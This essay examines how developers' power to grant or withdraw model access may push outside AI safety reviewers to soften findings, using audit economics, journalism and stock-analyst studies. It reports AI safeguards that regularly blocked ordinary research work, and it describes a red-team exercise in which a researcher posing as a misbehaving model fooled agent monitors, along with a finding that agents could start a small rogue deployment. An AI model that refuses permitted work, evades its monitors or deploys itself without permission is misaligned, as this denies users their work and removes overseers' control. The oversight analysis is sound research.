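# How the threat of losing model access can influence outside AI safety reviewers

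## Outside reviewers and the access they depend on

Developers of AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide who may use or test what they build. Some of the safety testing is done by outside reviewers, who are people or organizations outside the developer that assess the safety of its models or practices. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model deceives its users or works around its controls. Governments and customers rely on the reviewers' reports because they have few other ways to check a developer's account of its product. Reviewers need access to the model to do this work, and in most cases the developer can refuse, reduce or end that access when it likes.

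Access leverage is the influence a developer gains over outside reviewers by deciding whether they may return. It need not involve a threat, since a reviewer who hopes to test the next model may go easy on the current one without being asked. Softening means making a finding milder than the evidence warrants, whether through a study's scope, wording or timing, or by not reporting the finding at all. Journalism has a related problem called access journalism, in which reporters go easy on powerful sources to keep contact with them. It is hard to establish whether safety reviewers do something similar, because a softened report on a bad model looks much like an honest report on a better one.

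### Four kinds of reviewer

The best-known reviewers are organizations to which developers give pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model, or to see material about it, before the public can use it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research concentrates on deception. Its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo's *Scheming research* lists under July 2026, covered strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", the covert pursuit of a goal that the model's overseers do not share. SecureBio works on biological risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its testers, along with the American and British government institutes. Assessors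 of OpenAI's o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) as well as the final launch candidates.

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a period, with access like an employee's. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic red teaming (deliberately trying to find weaknesses in) the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR (2026) presented the exercise partly as practice for embedding evaluators in developers. That autumn, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a plan for six people from Apollo to work within OpenAI for four months.

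Governments also have testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. These institutes also rely largely on cooperation with developers, but governments have other tools if a developer refuses to cooperate. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay that drew a long discussion among safety researchers, leaves governments out for roughly this reason, since they probably have a good deal of leverage over developers that other outsiders lack.

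Most independent researchers, many of them academics, have no invitation and no contract beyond the standard customer terms. They use the public product or an API account, which lets a program send requests to a developer's model and receive answers. The developer can suspend that account. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) backed an open letter arguing that company policies can discourage this kind of testing. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many such researchers do not report the flaws they find, or they tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

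### What each level of access lets a reviewer establish

"Access" covers very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common vocabulary that separates access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

A reviewer with access only to the public model can show that a product does something harmful. Finding no harm proves much less, because the product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave too small a sample for reliable statistics. This testing also happens only after the public has the model.

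Pre-release testing usually means black-box access, in which the reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers without seeing the model's internal workings. Reviewers can learn much more if the developer adds to this access. For example, if the ordinary version of a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the reviewer cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, makes this much easier to determine and gives a better estimate of what an attacker could extract after defeating the safeguards. Reasoning traces, the text a model generates on the way to its answer, can reveal deliberate underperformance where the answer alone would look like a genuine failure. Even with this added access, prompting covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods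 have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behavior.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. It also lets reviewers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), which can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. White-box access lets reviewers see the activations and gradients, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs and as it learns. Researchers have used these methods on openly released models to find harmful behavior that prompting missed.

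Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels.

| Level | The model | Information | Time | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and reasoning traces | Basic facts about training data and deployment; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses; basic assurance |
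| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Firmer estimates of ability; targeted stress tests of safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the safety filters | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and details of the datasets | More than 20 business days | The limits of the model's abilities; whether the developer's reported results hold up |

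Outside reviewers have often had less access than even the lowest row describes. The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. They also knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. That has probably begun to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's November announcement that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would do so for OpenAI's models, chiefly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

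Internal documents and conversations with staff let a reviewer test the developer's claims as well as its model. A reviewer may get only a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A full set of transcripts would show whether a low score reflects a real limit or a poor test. Reviewers can also use documents and conversations with staff to investigate questions they couldn't settle by testing the model. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the monitoring and procedures around it.

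METR's work in early 2026 gives some idea of what reviewers can learn with more than API access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access allowed METR to make a statement about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The assessment also drew on the METR researcher's three weeks at Anthropic. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort,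 although monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR could not have learned this through an API account. Reviewers cannot always publish the evidence they see, however. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### The model as object and as tool

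Besides reviewing AI models, reviewers increasingly use them to write the code for their tests, read through transcripts and run experiments. A developer that closes a reviewer's account can therefore interrupt work that isn't about the developer's own models.

The two uses can be closely linked, as they are at METR. It accepts no funding from AI companies but acknowledges "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Beth Barnes of METR wrote that the organization is "not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave as one example the free access that several developers provide for research even when METR is not evaluating anything of theirs. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, defined as having no equity in the company under review and no financial or operational dependence on it. Free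 tokens from that company are hard to reconcile with operational independence, at least if the reviewer would struggle to replace them.

*Model access for third-parties* contains a guess that safeguards were not yet getting in researchers' way, but several people in the discussion disagreed. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy AI. A researcher at Forethought, which studies long-term strategy, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable regularly blocked ordinary conceptual work. A METR employee thought that having to work under Fable's safeguards all the time would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research, where the same model is both the research tool and the object of study.

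Losing access to a model matters more as models improve. The essay uses projections in which, by February 2029, the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up ninefold. These projections are speculative and, according to the essay, probably overstate the gap, because outsiders do more of the kinds of work that AI helps with less. Still, reviewers have more to fear from losing access to a developer's model if they use it for most of their work than if they only write about it.

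### How a reviewer loses access

The simplest way for a developer to end a reviewer's access is to let it lapse. An invitation often covers one model or a fixed period, as with Apollo's four months at OpenAI. The developer doesn't have to announce that it won't renew the invitation, and the reviewer may never learn why.

Developers can also give reviewers access late or for only a short time. In July 2026, testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Developers may also provide more limited access, such as a version of the model with its safeguards on, or a single connection, with a cap on requests, that several testing groups must share. In the mid-2026 discussion, one participant wrote that Apollo had no access to Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research, whereas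 METR had publicly reported testing GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions. Reviewers can still publish a study under these limits, but it is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

The most direct way for a developer to cut off a researcher's access is to suspend their API account. The researcher finds out when requests stop working. Suspension most threatens independent researchers, because an ordinary account may be the only access they have.

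Outsiders would struggle to notice most of the other losses. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename. There are sound security reasons for this, but it also means that a test that never took place leaves no public trace. In one online thread, a METR employee was pressed on whether METR would speak up if a developer denied it access it needed. The employee guessed that METR would complain to the developer first and wait for the model's release before going public, unless the missing access left an imminent catastrophe possible, in which case it would tell the government. The employee stressed that this was only a guess. Another participant thought METR had good reason to keep any special access quiet while "we are relying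 solely on their goodwill", so that developers would not face requests from everyone else. Others in the thread found that reasoning alarming.

Even a visible cut in access has several possible explanations. Axios attributed the shorter testing windows to the pace of releases and the cost of computing. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testing takes up staff time, and that deep access could expose trade secrets or help an attacker if it leaked. A reviewer who gets four days to test a model, after getting three weeks for the last one, cannot easily tell whether the developer was in a hurry or held a grudge.

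### Voluntary access, then and now

The goodwill matters because most access is voluntary, apart from some recent legal duties. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited connections to the same dependence. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's embedded evaluators but noted that nobody had forced the company to accept them. SE Gyges, a critic of these arrangements, takes the harshest view. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title's question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is a fair description of METR's formal powers, but a reviewer can still embarrass a company it has no power over, and a developer that expels a well-known evaluator would be expected to explain why.

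Voluntary access has nonetheless grown a great deal. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4 in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release that year. Many people in AI safety assumed that METR had an ongoing relationship with the developers after that, but as of spring 2024 it seemed to have had no further special access. At that point, Google DeepMind's limited sharing with the British institute was the only recent case on the public record of a developer giving an outside evaluator a model before release to test for dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

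METR's *Updates* for 2026 include pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. The 2024 entries are mostly comments on draft government guidance and news about hiring and funding, and in the spring of that year METR had little access that a developer could withdraw.

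## How the power to end access can change a finding

For decades, accounting researchers have studied a problem much like access leverage, because a company usually chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. One of them, Linda DeAngelo, published two papers on the subject in 1981 and gave one influential explanation of how this arrangement can bias an auditor's judgment.

### A client's hold over its auditor

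DeAngelo's argument in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), as explained in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), starts with the cost of taking on a client. An auditor has to learn how a new client's business and books work, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms competing for the client bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as "low balling", and expect to recover the loss from later fees. In an invented example, the first audit costs $100,000 and each later one costs $70,000. A firm that bids $80,000 a year would lose $20,000 on the first audit and earn back $10,000 on each later one.

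Those later earnings are "client-specific quasi-rents", income above cost that the auditor receives only while it keeps that client. If the client leaves after a year, the auditor has a net loss of $20,000. This gives the client bargaining power, even if nobody mentions leaving.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist this pressure. If they learn that the auditor bent its findings to please one client, they may leave too. The income the auditor expects from them therefore acts as a "collateral bond", a kind of deposit that it forfeits if caught cheating. Large firms have more to forfeit, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein had doubts about this account, partly because nobody had shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve.

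A developer has leverage over a safety reviewer whenever the reviewer expects something valuable from it that no one else can provide. Future access fits that description better than audit fees do, because an auditor that loses a client can look for another, but only Anthropic can let a reviewer test an unreleased Claude model. Even a reviewer that refuses all payment therefore has something to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the result as "implicit pressure" on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could put their access at risk.

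### When softening pays

Suppose a reviewer has found something that would embarrass a developer, and can report it bluntly or in a softened form. The choice depends on five quantities:

- p_b is the chance that a blunt report ends the reviewer's access.
- p_s is the chance that a softened report ends it.
- F is the present value of future access, with later years counting for less.
- q is the chance that someone exposes the softening.
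- R is the reputational loss that follows exposure.

A reviewer that reports bluntly can expect to keep access worth (1 − p_b) × F. One that softens can expect (1 − p_s) × F, minus an expected reputational loss of q × R. Softening therefore pays when

(p_b − p_s) × F > q × R

The left side is the value of the access that softening protects, and the right side is the damage it risks.

The figures in this example are invented. Access is worth 1 a year, starting next year, and the discount factor is 0.8, so next year's access is worth 0.8 today, the following year's is worth 0.64, and all future access is worth F = 4. The reviewer thinks a blunt report has a 15% chance of ending its access and a softened one has a 2% chance. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the softening would be exposed, which would cause a reputational loss of 5. Softening therefore has an expected benefit of (0.15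 − 0.02) × 4 = 0.52 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.50, which leaves the reviewer slightly better off if it softens the report.

Suppose the developer guarantees access for the next two years, whatever the reviewer reports. The reviewer can no longer lose those years, worth 0.8 and 0.64, so F falls to 2.56. Softening the finding now protects only 0.33 and still risks 0.50, so the reviewer no longer benefits from it. Proposals to guarantee access in advance rely on this effect.

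Small changes in the numbers can change the result in this example. If the reviewer put the chance of exposure at 11% instead of 10%, softening wouldn't be worthwhile even without the guarantee. The real values are unknown, and the condition leaves out any dislike the reviewer has of misleading people. But it is useful for seeing which changes would make softening more or less tempting.

The reviewer acts on its own estimates of p_b and p_s, which may be wrong. A developer that would never punish a critic still has access leverage over a reviewer that fears it might. One unexplained exclusion could lead every reviewer that hears about it to raise its estimate of p_b, even if the developer had an innocent reason.

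Reviewers may not consciously weigh the risk of losing access. *Contingent economic rents* describes an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the five largest accounting firms at the time. The experiment varied whether there was low balling (setting the initial audit fee below cost) and whether the client also provided revenue for work other than auditing. Income that depended on keeping the client strengthened the partners' initial desire for a long relationship, and they then tended to interpret information in the client's favor before they had reached a decision. A reviewer affected in this way could sincerely deny having softened a finding, because the bias acts before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. The experiment involved accountants and money, so it is only indirect evidence about safety testers and access.

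### How selection makes reports milder

If a developer doesn't invite blunter reviewers back, the reports as a group can become milder, even if every reviewer writes exactly what they believe. Blunter reviewers may set a lower bar for calling a result dangerous, or put the worst finding in the first line.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer starts with five blunt reviewers and five mild ones. Each year it drops 15% of the blunt reviewers and 2% of the mild ones. After five years it can expect to have about 2.2 blunt reviewers and 4.5 mild ones. Blunt reviewers would then make up about a third of the group, down from half, and after ten years they would make up about a fifth.

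Hiring replacements does little to keep the share of blunt reviewers from falling. If the developer fills every vacancy, and new reviewers are equally likely to be blunt or mild, only about 36% of reviewers are blunt after five years. That share eventually settles near 12%, because blunt newcomers leave faster than mild ones.

The developer doesn't have to intend any of this. Its staff may find blunt reviewers harder to work with and renew the agreements that went smoothly. Checking each reviewer's report against the underlying data wouldn't uncover the problem, since every report is honest. An investigator would have to compare the reviewers who stayed with those who left, and find out why they left.

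Selection also happens before the first invitation. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, developers of the most advanced models largely control who tests them, what the testers assess and what becomes public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that legal protection and institutional standing also affect who can carry out assessments that matter. A blunt researcher without a well-known institution may never get the access that a developer could later withdraw.

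### Where softening can enter

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's judgment, that the auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Softening a review can reduce the chance of either. A reviewer's choice of question and level of effort affect what it discovers, and its wording, timing and silence affect what other people learn.

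A reviewer can avoid an unwelcome answer by asking about something else. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticizes a "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, a company that sold automated hiring tools, because Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions. A reviewer can also narrow its questions unprompted, by proposing only tests it expects the developer to accept. For example, it might test whether a model can write malicious code but not whether the developer's monitoring would detect it. Everything in the finished report could still be accurate. A narrow scope may also have an innocent explanation, such as a lack of time or expertise.

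A reviewer who expects trouble for reporting a problem, such as losing access, has less reason to search hard for one, and a weak search is more likely to miss a real problem. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every 200 attempts, on average. A reviewer who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it happen, and one who makes 500 has about a 92% chance. Either could miss it and truthfully write that they "found no evidence" of the behavior. Effort also includes skill and persistence, such as trying a better prompt after the first one fails, and readers can't easily judge these from a count of attempts.

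A reviewer worried about losing access can soften a result by choosing among several true descriptions of it. "The model completed most steps of the attack" and "the model showed partial ability under artificial conditions" could describe the same transcript. The reviewer can also compare the model with a more dangerous rival instead of a safer predecessor, or put the main finding in an appendix. Excessive caveats are hard to challenge because caveats are often necessary, but readers can catch softened wording if the report includes enough of the data.

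A report published a month after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. The date of testing matters too, because a developer that chooses it can avoid a week when its systems are in poor shape. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) distinguish between assessments that happen at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. A reviewer that commits to a publication date before seeing the results has less opportunity to delay the report.

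A reviewer can tell the developer about a problem and publish nothing. If criminals could exploit the flaw, this may be the responsible course until the developer has fixed it. But the reviewer is softening the finding if they stay silent after the fix, or if they kept quiet all along to win the developer's gratitude. The public can't tell these cases apart, and usually doesn't know that there was a finding.

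Some of these routes are much more likely to be exposed than others. A critic can compare a mild summary with the results in the same report, but can't do this for a test the reviewer decided not to run. Suppose the chance of exposure in the earlier example were 2% instead of 10%. The risk from softening would fall from 0.50 to 0.10, and the reviewer would gain from softening if it lowered the chance of losing access by more than 2.5 percentage points. A calculating reviewer would therefore soften mostly through its choice of questions and how much effort it makes. People who look for softening in the wording of published reports are looking where it is easiest to catch and therefore probably less common.

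### What pushes the other way

A developer invites outside reviewers partly because people don't fully trust its own claims. Simunic and Stein describe a theory of auditing in which companies have a similar need for credibility. Investors can't see whether a company's managers are honest or observe the details of an audit, so honest managers pay for an auditor whose name investors trust. If this holds for AI, a developer that drops a respected critic loses some of the credibility it wanted from outside review, so p_b may be low.

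This protection fails if the developer needs only a signature. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party for an annual audit starting in 2028. That makes it harder to go without a reviewer, but a developer that does the hiring can still look for a lenient one, which accountants call opinion-shopping. A study in *The Accounting Review*, summarized by the American Accounting Association, found that competition for clients encouraged opinion-shopping in audits of companies' internal financial controls. The problem was among companies that switched auditors. Those that shopped for an opinion but kept their auditor were no more likely than other companies to restate their finances later. According to the study, as the association quotes it, new auditors want to keep a client until they "recover start-up costs" and are more open to pressure until then. This is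 close to DeAngelo's mechanism, and it suggests that a new testing group with one recent invitation may be easier to influence than an established one.

Reviewers that work with several developers depend less on any one of them. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) treats having income spread across clients as the main private incentive for auditors to do good work. Some evidence suggests that such incentives can outweigh dependence. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined audits of 6,747 American companies for 1996 by the largest accounting firms. No client accounted for as much as 0.2% of a firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies it audited, but the average client accounted for about 8% of a local office's business. If dependence made auditors lenient, these offices should have treated their biggest clients more leniently.

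Reynolds and Francis found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the year if it was more important to their local office. In the wider sample, auditors also seemed to allow larger clients less freedom in their accounting. Reynolds and Francis concluded that the auditors were protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits, since a bad audit of a prominent client does more damage. But the study can't rule out that auditors are lenient with all their clients, because it was designed on the assumption that they treat smaller ones objectively.

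The result may not apply to AI, either. Reynolds and Francis point out that a lawsuit to recover a 10% loss in General Motors' market value would claim more than the annual global revenue of any Big Five audit firm. A nonprofit that writes a mild report on a chatbot doesn't face a risk on that scale, so R is probably much smaller for safety reviewers than for those auditors.

Working with several developers also protects a reviewer only if the other developers value honesty. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example has equally valuable access to three more developers, all of which would end that access if someone exposed the softening. R rises from 5 to 17, and the risk from softening rises to 1.70, far above the 0.52 that softening protects. Now suppose those developers don't mind softening and dislike critics, so that a blunt report about one of them puts access to all four at risk.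 F is then 16, and softening protects 2.08 against a risk of 0.50. Reviewers depend on the goodwill of a small group of companies, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so developers may well notice how a reviewer treated their rivals.

Reputation does not restrain a reviewer if nobody checks the reviewer's work. *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a mathematical study of financial auditing, finds that auditors work harder when an outside party checks more intensively, because they are more likely to be punished for wrongly giving a clean report. It also finds that outsiders check less when they expect the auditor to work hard. A safety reviewer with an excellent reputation may therefore get little scrutiny. Even a determined skeptic may be unable to repeat the reviewer's tests, especially if they involved an unreleased model or a version without safeguards.

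Publicity gives a developer another reason not to end a well-known critic's access, since it would have to explain the decision. This pressure is much weaker when an invitation quietly lapses or a graduate student's account stops working. Excluded reviewers may also keep quiet so that other developers don't see them as troublemakers.

Professional norms can prevent softening even if a reviewer would gain from it. Many researchers would be ashamed to mislead readers, and this shame adds to the losses on the right side of the condition. In the original example, the gain from softening exceeds the loss by only 0.02, so even slight reluctance would be enough to stop it. But norms give less protection against the unconscious bias in the experiment with audit partners, because people can't resist a bias they haven't noticed. Familiarity may make this worse for embedded evaluators. *Outsider Oversight*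 describes an auditor's length of service as a key influence on independence, and long service brings expertise as well as closeness to the company.

Concern for safety can lead a reviewer to soften a finding. A reviewer who expects the next model to be more dangerous will place a high value on being able to test it, which raises F. It may decide that the chance to give a warning later justifies a milder report now. The same argument can be made again for each later model. Under the selection process described above, the developer is more likely to drop a reviewer who rejects this argument every time.

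## What journalism and stock analysis show about withheld access

Like AI safety reviewers, reporters and stock analysts depend on the people they judge, and researchers have studied them for far longer. Withheld access can distort what they publish only if sources give critics less access than admirers, the access is worth having, and reporters or analysts soften their work to keep it. Researchers have measured the treatment of critics fairly well, mostly among stock analysts, but they know much less about how often anyone softens a judgment as a result.

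### The exchange between reporter and source

A reporter who covers a company or a government wants information that isn't public yet and quick answers before a deadline. The source wants coverage, preferably coverage that includes its own explanation. Neither has to promise the other anything, and the source can end the exchange by not returning calls. The reporter can still write the next story, but it will probably come out later and be less detailed than a competitor's.

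Access journalism comes from this exchange. A reporter may drop a harsh line, or give a company's explanation more room than it deserves, because they will need the company's cooperation for the next story. Readers aren't always worse off, since a reporter with good contacts learns things that others miss, and that can outweigh the harm of some gentle coverage.

For *Meet the Press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and then interviewed 18 of them. According to *How Financial Journalists Work*, LeCompte's summary of the 2018 version of the research, the survey took place in April and May of that year. About 75% of the journalists dealt with companies' media-relations staff, and 63% used private contacts with management. When asked what mattered most in their jobs, 94% named accuracy and 81% named timeliness. A contact in management can help with both by confirming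 a figure in a few minutes. A company that stops answering can therefore make a journalist look worse at the job, even if the journalist's editor would welcome a critical story.

The journalists regarded holding companies to account as one of their most important aims. But Call and colleagues found that journalists "often face negative consequences" for articles that show a company in an unfavorable light. Negative consequences include more than lost access, so the finding doesn't show how often a journalist loses a source over a critical story. It also relies on the journalists' own accounts. A journalist whose contact stops replying may blame a recent story when the contact was just busy, and few journalists would admit to softening a story to avoid trouble with a company.

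In *Financial journalism in today's high-frequency news and information era*, Strauß (2018) drew on 22 expert interviews and a survey of 40 financial journalists in the United States, and found that journalists' work fell short of the ideal of the active watchdog. Fear of losing sources could explain this gap, but so could a shortage of time.

### How companies treat the analysts who rate them

A stock analyst at a brokerage forecasts companies' earnings and recommends whether investors should buy, hold or sell their shares. The managers of those companies know the business best, so the analyst wants to talk to the people whose performance is under review. Analysts are more useful than reporters for studying how access can be used as leverage because they make dated, numerical forecasts, which researchers can check against the earnings companies announce each quarter.

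Access to management is valuable to analysts partly because their customers want it. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) describe it as one of the most highly valued services in the business. It also seems to help analysts' careers. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) looked at brokerages that closed, which put all their analysts on the job market at once. Analysts whom companies had often let ask questions early in earnings calls fared better than colleagues from the same brokerage. According to the study, some of this advantage reflected skill as well as connections.

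Private conversations between managers and analysts leave no public record, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for their effects on earnings forecasts. They reasoned that when an analyst starts getting more information from a company, the analyst's forecasts of its earnings should become more accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. They therefore compared each analyst's relative accuracy before and after a recommendation.

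Suppose two analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings are usually off by 5 cents a share. One recommends buying the stock and is then off by only 3 cents, while the other recommends selling and is still off by 5. If the company's earnings had become easier to predict, both analysts should have improved. The difference suggests that the first analyst was getting better information.

Chen and Matsumoto found this pattern among stock analysts. Those who made more favorable recommendations improved more in relative accuracy than those who made less favorable ones. The sample included roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

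The university's headline slightly overstates the evidence. An analyst who has just recommended buying a stock may follow it more closely, which could improve the forecasts without any help from management. A difference between the two groups also doesn't show whether companies cut off critics' access or gave admirers extra help. That distinction matters less to an analyst deciding what to write, since either practice discourages criticism.

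In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, Mayew (2008) studied a form of access that anyone can observe, the chance to ask a question on an earnings call. On these calls, a company's managers present the latest results, then take questions from analysts and can choose who gets to ask. In transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005, analysts with more favorable current recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and analysts who downgraded a stock tended to have less access.

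Mayew argues that an answer can be worth more to the analyst who asked for it, even though everyone on the call hears it, because it fits with something only that analyst knows. An analyst who has spent a week telephoning a company's suppliers, for example, might ask when one component will arrive. Rival analysts hear the date too, but they can't do much with it. An analyst who is passed over loses the chance to ask such questions. Mike Mayo, a prominent Wall Street analyst, made a similar complaint to a Senate committee in 2002, suggesting that companies could handicap an analyst by denying access to their calls.

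The transcripts are limited because they contain only the questions people asked, and some critics may not have tried to speak. But a company can produce this pattern without removing anyone from the call, simply by giving friendly analysts more time.

### What friendly questioners can hide

In *Casting conference calls*, Lauren Cohen, Dong Lou and Christopher Malloy studied what a company's choice of questioners on these calls reveals about the company. Companies that called disproportionately on analysts who recommended their stock went on to perform worse than others, with more disappointing earnings and more frequent corrections to their past accounts.

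The researchers measured the effect with a hypothetical investment strategy that bet against companies favoring bullish questioners and bought shares in companies that did not. It earned up to 1.49% a month more than standard risk models predict, or almost 18% a year. The researchers found similar evidence in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. In the United States, companies were more likely to favor bullish questioners if the companies had barely met earnings expectations, or if their accounts relied heavily on adjustments that leave room for managers' judgment.

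*Playing Favorites*, an earlier version of the research, gives the example of Sealed Air. Eleven analysts covered the company, but on its April 2007 earnings call it took questions only from some of those who had rated it highly. They joked with the chief executive, complimented the company on its quarter, and did not press for details about the next one. Three months later, according to the finance publication *CFO*, Sealed Air missed expectations and reported its first quarter of negative cash flow.

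These results suggest that companies with bad news coming have the most reason to choose who questions them. They also suggest that investors didn't take enough notice. If investors had marked down every company that avoided its critics, share prices would already have reflected the problem and avoiding critics would not have helped. Yet anyone could have checked the published recommendations of the people who asked questions. The same check would be much harder for AI safety reviews, because developers rarely name the reviewers they decided not to invite.

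All of this can happen even if every analyst is honest. The analysts who joked with Sealed Air's chief executive may have sincerely liked the company, and the company may have called on them for that reason. This is the selection effect described in the previous section, in which a group becomes less critical even though nobody in it changes their mind.

Some evidence suggests that analysts also adjust what they publish. Francis and Philbrick (1993) found that analysts tended to issue optimistic forecasts to cultivate relationships with management. Ke and Yu (2006) reported that analysts trying to please managers issued optimistic forecasts first and pessimistic ones later. The early forecast makes the company look good, and the later one gives it an easy target to beat. An analyst can favor a company this way and may even end up with a more accurate final forecast.

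Access is not the only possible reason for such behavior. Many analysts worked for banks that also sold services to the companies they rated, so they had a financial reason to rate those companies favorably even if they didn't want private access to managers. A change in the rules on private disclosure makes it possible to examine the role of access more directly.

### A ban on private tips

In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD). *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research (Digest Summary)* (Bilney, 2015) explains that the rule aimed to make companies' managers disclose important information to all investors at the same time. A manager could no longer lawfully reward a friendly analyst with early news of the quarter's profits.

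This makes the rule a natural experiment, an outside change that researchers can study much as they would a change they had made themselves. If analysts had been going easy on companies in return for private tips, and the rule cut off those tips, analysts should have become more willing to criticize.

Some evidence fits that prediction. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon repeated and extended an earlier study of how analysts revise their recommendations after major news. They found that recommendations responded more evenly to good and bad news after the reforms, which is roughly what we would expect if analysts applied the same standard to both.

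But it's hard to credit Regulation FD with the change, because Chen and Palmon treat it together with a second reform, the 2003 Global Settlement between American regulators and large investment banks over conflicts of interest in the banks' research. A fall in bias after 2003 could have come from separating research from banking and had little to do with access. Analysts also weren't clearly lenient before the reforms. Before 2000, they already downgraded companies more often than they upgraded them after major bad news.

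The evidence that favoritism survived is more direct. All the calls Mayew studied took place after the rule came into force, and companies still gave more of the questions to analysts who recommended their stock. This didn't break the rule, since everyone heard the answers. Cohen told CFO that there was nothing illegal about calling on bullish analysts ahead of bearish ones. Without calls from before 2000, the results can't show whether favoritism was worse then, or whether companies turned to the calls because the rule barred private tips.

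Private access also remained valuable. Brokerages hold conferences where selected clients can meet companies' managers, and Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) examined whether hosting these conferences helped a brokerage's own analysts. Researchers can observe the relationship created by hosting, whereas many earlier studies, they note, had measured access only indirectly, for example by how close an analyst lived to a company or whether an analyst and a manager had attended the same university.

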